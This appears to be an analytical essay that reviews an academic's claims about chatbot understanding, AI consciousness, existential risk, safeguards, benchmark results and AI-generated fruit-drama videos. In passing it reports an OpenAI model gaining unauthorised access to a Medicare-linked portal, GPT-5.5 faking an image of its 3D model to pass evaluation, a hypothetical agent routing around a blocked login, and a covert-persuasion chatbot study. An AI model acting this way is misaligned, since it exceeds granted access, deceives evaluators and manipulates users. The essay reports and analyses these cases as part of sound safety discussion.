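Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "understanding" means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the word has no agreed definition, so whether a machine understands can depend on the definition used. Lin separates functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience. On this distinction, Shafiabady is right that chatbots lack human-like understanding. But they have a good deal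 of functional understanding, though it is more uneven than a person's, and her essay leaves this out.

### Are they conscious?

Shafiabady writes, with good reason, that language performance is not evidence of consciousness. Models learn from text in which people describe pain and joy, so they could produce similar descriptions without feeling anything. This removes only one kind of evidence for consciousness and doesn't show that chatbots aren't conscious.

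Seth makes a fuller sceptical case, questioning the assumption behind most arguments for conscious AI that the right computation is enough to produce experience, whatever hardware it runs on. Seth argues that a brain has no clear division between software and hardware. Some neurons, for instance, apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and Seth argues that a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is itself a computation. Seth thinks that being alive is probably necessary for consciousness, but admits that this is a minority view with no conclusive argument for it.

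In "Illusions of AI consciousness", an article in Science, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino mainly worry about what will happen if people come to believe that AI is conscious. If society gave AI systems a right to survive, it might be unable to shut down a dangerous one. They recommend building systems that seem and work more like tools. The article often gets them grouped with the sceptics, but the risk they describe is a reason to be careful with the belief and doesn't show that it is false. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a reply by a philosopher, supports the recommendation but adds that unwavering confidence that AI is not conscious is also dangerous, since people might mistreat systems that can suffer.

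Hammond argues that the possibility of AI consciousness deserves to be taken seriously. Brains and artificial neural networks often develop similar internal representations when they learn similar things. On one theory, consciousness is the brain's model of its own attention, and Hammond suggests that this model helps people learn new skills. If so, training AI systems to handle long, unfamiliar tasks might produce something with the same function. The argument is weakest where it moves from having the same function to having experiences, a step Seth disputes. Hammond doesn't claim certainty and thinks most kinds of AI are not conscious.

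Experts are divided too. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on consciousness, and forecasts are weak evidence. Shafiabady writes that descriptions of AI as conscious "are wrong", but no one knows that. She could have defended the weaker claim that there is no good evidence of consciousness in chatbots.

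### Who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes?

The warning about responsibility doesn't depend on the answers to these questions. A hospital that acts on a chatbot's bad advice is responsible for its decision, whether or not the chatbot has a mind. Shafiabady made the same point about company boards that blame AI for redundancies.

Shafiabady suggests that people will trust chatbots too much if they believe that chatbots think, which ties her warning too closely to understanding. Reliability doesn't depend only on understanding, since a thermometer is usually right without understanding anything and experts can be wrong about subjects they understand well. It is safer to base trust on how often a system makes mistakes at the given task and whether anyone checks its output.

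Lin describes two cases that show the danger. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed citations to cases that ChatGPT had made up. Some courts responded by ordering lawyers to disclose any use of AI, though Lin objects that such orders don't always target the actual problem of invented sources. Disclosure rules may also achieve little. In one analysis Lin cites, about 70% of academic journals had AI policies, but authors rarely disclosed their use of AI, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without.

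In the first of two medical trials in Lin's review, however, doctors seem to have relied on AI too little. In this randomised trial from 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the AI wrote a synthesis of the doctor's assessment and its own. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

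These averages don't show how often doctors accepted a wrong answer from the AI, which is the error Shafiabady fears. But they suggest that her advice to keep human judgement "firmly in place" is incomplete. In the first trial, doctors had the final say and made little use of better advice. Doctors in the follow-up trial did better under a different procedure, so an organisation also has to decide how people and the AI will work together.

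## What harm does Shafiabady expect from more capable AI?

Shafiabady has warned of two harms. In October 2025 she wrote that AI threatens human survival because more capable systems are easier to misuse and harder to control. In April 2026 she and Theresa Dicke wrote that AI-generated videos can gradually shape people's behaviour. The first warning is reasonable, though most of her evidence for it is expert opinion. The second is convincing about viewing habits, but she and Dicke give little evidence that the videos change other behaviour.

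### The October 2025 answer

In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, Shafiabady says that AI does pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. She describes current systems as narrow AI, which has limited abilities for specific tasks, not general AI, which would have human-level intelligence. But she says leading models are rapidly gaining general-purpose abilities, which makes large-scale misuse more likely and can erode human control.

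An AI system that can do many things is more useful to a criminal than one that only forecasts temperatures. A system that writes software and explains biology could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and many people can use it at once.

Shafiabady doesn't explain how control would erode. It could happen if a system completes its task by means nobody approved. In a small example from June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

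The biggest gap in her answer is that she doesn't explain how that harm could lead to extinction, though she had fewer than 200 words. A cyberattack could close hospitals across a country without threatening the human species.

The other four experts gave these reasons:

- Seyedali Mirjalili (yes) worries more about humans using AI to destroy civilisation than about AI taking over. He thinks AI weapons could reduce human control and start an arms race, or even a world war.
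- Aaron Snoswell (no) calls current systems "stochastic parrots", which imitate intelligence by matching patterns. He thinks the real risk is that people make poor choices about how to build and use them.
- Sarah Vivienne Bentley (no) argues that humans write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat is human.
- Simon Coghlan (no) sees little evidence that a devastating superintelligence is coming soon. He fears that talk of one distracts from present harms, such as biased automated decisions, and from climate change.

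The three-to-two count makes the experts look more divided than they were. Snoswell, Bentley and Mirjalili all thought the danger came from human decisions, but only Mirjalili counted this as an existential risk from AI. Shafiabady's argument about misuse also concerns human decisions. The experts disagreed more clearly about how capable AI will become, since Snoswell and Coghlan both thought the current approach was seriously limited.

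### How good is the evidence?

Shafiabady's first piece of evidence comes from surveys that asked AI researchers to estimate the danger. She gives their median answer as about 5% for an extinction-level outcome "in this century". She doesn't name the surveys, but the figure matches the largest one, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. On extinction, each researcher saw one of three questions:

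| What might cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

None of the three questions was about this century, and the closest one covers the period up to 2123. All three also include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, so 5% is not an estimate for extinction alone. These inaccuracies are small, and the 5% figure is correct.

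A bigger problem is that the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Different researchers answered each question, but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have had similar views. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked.

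Answers also varied widely around the median. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection. The organisers asked the audience at Harvard a similar question before the event, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

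AI researchers aren't necessarily good forecasters, either. In the same 2023 survey, they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. That error was about the speed of progress, so it doesn't show that the 5% estimate is too low, but it is a reason not to treat it as a measurement. Shafiabady's conclusion that the risk is "not negligible" doesn't need an exact figure, because even a 1% chance of such a large harm would justify serious precautions.

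Her second piece of evidence is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes in full. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Shafiabady correctly says that "hundreds" signed it; *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) counts more than 350 experts and public figures. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people with very different estimates of the risk could sign it. Experts' estimates range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy).

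Shafiabady also cites the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at a British summit in November 2023. The declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but a catastrophe need not be existential, and the declaration doesn't mention extinction.

Her last point, that AI companies track hazards such as biological and cyber attacks, has held up best. On its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic acknowledges that the model is capable enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry for someone to misuse it to launch wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons. This is stronger evidence than the survey or the two statements, because it concerns what an existing system can do.

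### Is AI still narrow?

Shafiabady's description of AI as narrow was already doubtful in October 2025. Later that month, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published the *Remote Labor Index*, a test of whether AI can do paid freelance work. Its 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Professionals had completed each one, in a median of 11.5 hours and at a median price of $200.

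An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. One brief asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

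The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects in 240. Agents often submitted incomplete or corrupted files, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects in 240.

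Part of the rise came from better test conditions. When the Center for AI Safety evaluated Fable 5, it let the agent spend up to 24 hours and $150 on each project, use more than 30 professional applications, and revise its work after criticism from a second AI agent. The choice of model also mattered, since the three models the centre tested this way scored from 6.3% to 15.8%.

The agent behind the 2.5% result doesn't fit Shafiabady's definition of narrow AI as a system for a dedicated task, because it attempts logos, floor plans and sound effects, even though it usually does them badly. Mazeika and colleagues make this point by comparing AI with the calculator, which automated the job of human calculators but could not do the new jobs those people moved into. They argue that current AI systems differ because they have general cognitive skills.

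But a score of 41.3% doesn't make Fable 5.2 a general AI in Shafiabady's sense. It fails most of the projects, and the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, joining a team or handling physical objects. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

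The comparison with people is also a little unusual because each project measures the AI against a specialist, and few people could match specialists in both animation and architecture. Current systems are therefore broader than most individuals but less reliable than professionals, and neither "narrow" nor "general" describes that combination well. Shafiabady's observation that models were rapidly gaining general abilities has proved much more accurate than her label, and more accurate than Snoswell's view that the gains were "incremental and unsustainable".

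### Does this fit her later essay?

In her essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Shafiabady writes that language models have no beliefs, goals or awareness. Most of the danger she described a few months earlier doesn't depend on a chatbot having goals, because someone who misuses one to plan a cyberattack supplies the goal.

Loss of control requires something like a goal, but not awareness. Suppose developers train an agent by rewarding it whenever it completes a task. If a login page blocks its usual route, the agent may look for another way through, because getting around obstacles often earned a reward in training. It keeps choosing actions that lead to a particular result, even if it doesn't want anything in the human sense. Saying flatly that these systems have no goals makes such behaviour harder to anticipate.

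The two pieces conflict over priorities. The essay describes debates about machine consciousness and human-level intelligence as a distraction from more immediate concerns, such as who controls AI and who answers for its mistakes. That is reasonable for consciousness. But in October 2025 she expected more misuse and less control mainly because AI was approaching general abilities, so how close it is to human level is hardly a distraction. Her later position is close to one that Coghlan gave as a reason for answering no.

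She may have changed her mind or been writing for a different purpose. She calls for stronger governance in both pieces, and a rule that makes companies answerable for their systems would help with the concerns in both.

### Has anyone adopted the safeguards?

Shafiabady asked for enforceable "red lines" that AI can't cross, rigorous testing before release, and independent evaluation as AI becomes more capable. As of December 2026, companies do a good deal of testing, but little is enforceable.

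Australia has a plan that covers part of her list. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. These companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they would also have to carry out risk assessments. The regulator could impose significant penalties.

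The Medicare incident prompted the plan. The government ordered a review in September and has accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. But the plan isn't law yet, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that the government has set no date for introducing the legislation. The duties announced so far concern how companies manage risk. A red line would be more specific, such as a ban on releasing any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons.

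Australia has also set up an AI Safety Institute. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton say its job is to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support action on risks.

The US Congress has passed no law requiring any of the three safeguards. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require independent evaluation.

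AI companies already do some of what Shafiabady wants. Anthropic tests its models before release and publishes the results. Fable 5.2 also has safeguards that pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, though researchers with a legitimate need can apply for fuller access. These safeguards are the closest thing to a red line in current practice, but Anthropic sets them and can change them. It has already adjusted the biology safeguards on Fable 5 because they blocked too many harmless questions. That may well have been sensible, but no outside body had to approve it. Outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research also evaluate some companies' models, by agreement with those companies.

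Mandatory testing would only help if the tests were good, and the Remote Labor Index shows how hard it can be to make good ones. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had calibrated on earlier models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while humans had given it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover this.

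### Why do people watch AI fruit dramas?

*Unethical brain rot* is about a much more ordinary harm. The fruit dramas that Shafiabady and Dicke describe have hundreds of millions of views, and one TikTok account has more than 3 million followers. The article explains the dramas' appeal mainly through psychology, which is closer to Dicke's field than to Shafiabady's.

The first explanation is variable reinforcement, in which unpredictable rewards make people persist, much as they do with slot machines. Suppose one video in five is entertaining. If it were always the fifth, a viewer who had just seen it would know that four dull ones came next and could easily stop. If the good videos come at random, every swipe has a 20% chance of finding one, so there is never an obvious point to stop.

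Shafiabady and Dicke also suggest that the stories are strange enough to make viewers curious but not disturbing enough to drive them away. They attribute this curiosity to cognitive dissonance, which is a bit of a stretch. That theory is mainly about the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one's beliefs, as when someone smokes despite knowing it is dangerous, rather than ordinary curiosity about how a story ends.

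Another explanation is moral disengagement, in which people relax their ethical judgement because a harm seems abstract or indirect. Viewers who would object to a realistic assault scene may tolerate the assault of a cartoon strawberry. This is plausible, but the concept usually describes how people excuse harm they do themselves, not harm they watch in a cartoon. Human-made soap operas have also drawn large audiences with betrayal and humiliation for decades. AI makes such stories much cheaper to produce.

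The last explanation is a feedback loop in which TikTok's recommendation system favours videos that hold attention, which encourages creators to make more of them. In an invented example, fruit dramas make up 10% of a feed, and people watch each one for twice as long as other videos. If the system allocates each day's places in proportion to the previous day's viewing time, the share of fruit dramas rises to about 18%, then 31%, then 47%, even if nobody wants a feed with that many.

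Based on these explanations, the article suggests pausing before the next video, marking unwanted ones as "not interested", and turning off automatic playback.

### Do generative systems gradually shape behaviour?

Shafiabady and Dicke conclude that generative systems "can gradually shape our behaviours", often without people noticing. This attributes to generative systems some of the influence that recommendation systems have. A generative system makes a fruit drama when an account owner asks for one, but a recommendation system determines who sees it and adjusts its recommendations based on how long they watch. The same would happen with videos made by people, though generative AI provides far more material to recommend.

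The claim also covers two effects. The first, that people spend more time watching, is quite likely, since the recommendation system selects videos for that. The second is that the videos change how people think or act elsewhere, for instance by normalising racism and misogyny. The article cites no study that tested the second effect, and research on similar videos doesn't settle the question either. The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI 'slop' to 'brain rot'* points out that the analysis in its headline found an association, not a cause, and that nobody measured cognition.

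*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the closest experiment on slow, hidden influence, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

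In this experiment, AI was far better at changing minds openly than gradually and in secret. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers mainly by producing more information faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This may help explain why open persuasion works better, since a covert chatbot that waits for the subject to come up has fewer chances to present information. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects in such studies have not appeared in the real world.

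These results make a general fear of gradual AI influence less convincing, but they don't directly test the claim about fruit dramas. The chatbot presented arguments about one policy, and the researchers measured opinions on that policy. A fruit drama doesn't argue for anything. If it influences viewers, it probably does so by making some behaviour seem normal or funny, which a question about economic policy would not detect. Exposure also differs, since a TikTok user can watch dozens of videos in an evening and the feed adapts to whatever holds their attention.

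A better test would be to remove fruit dramas from the feeds of randomly chosen TikTok users for a few months and leave other users' feeds alone. Researchers could then compare how long each group spent on the app and whether their attitudes to women and ethnic minorities had diverged.
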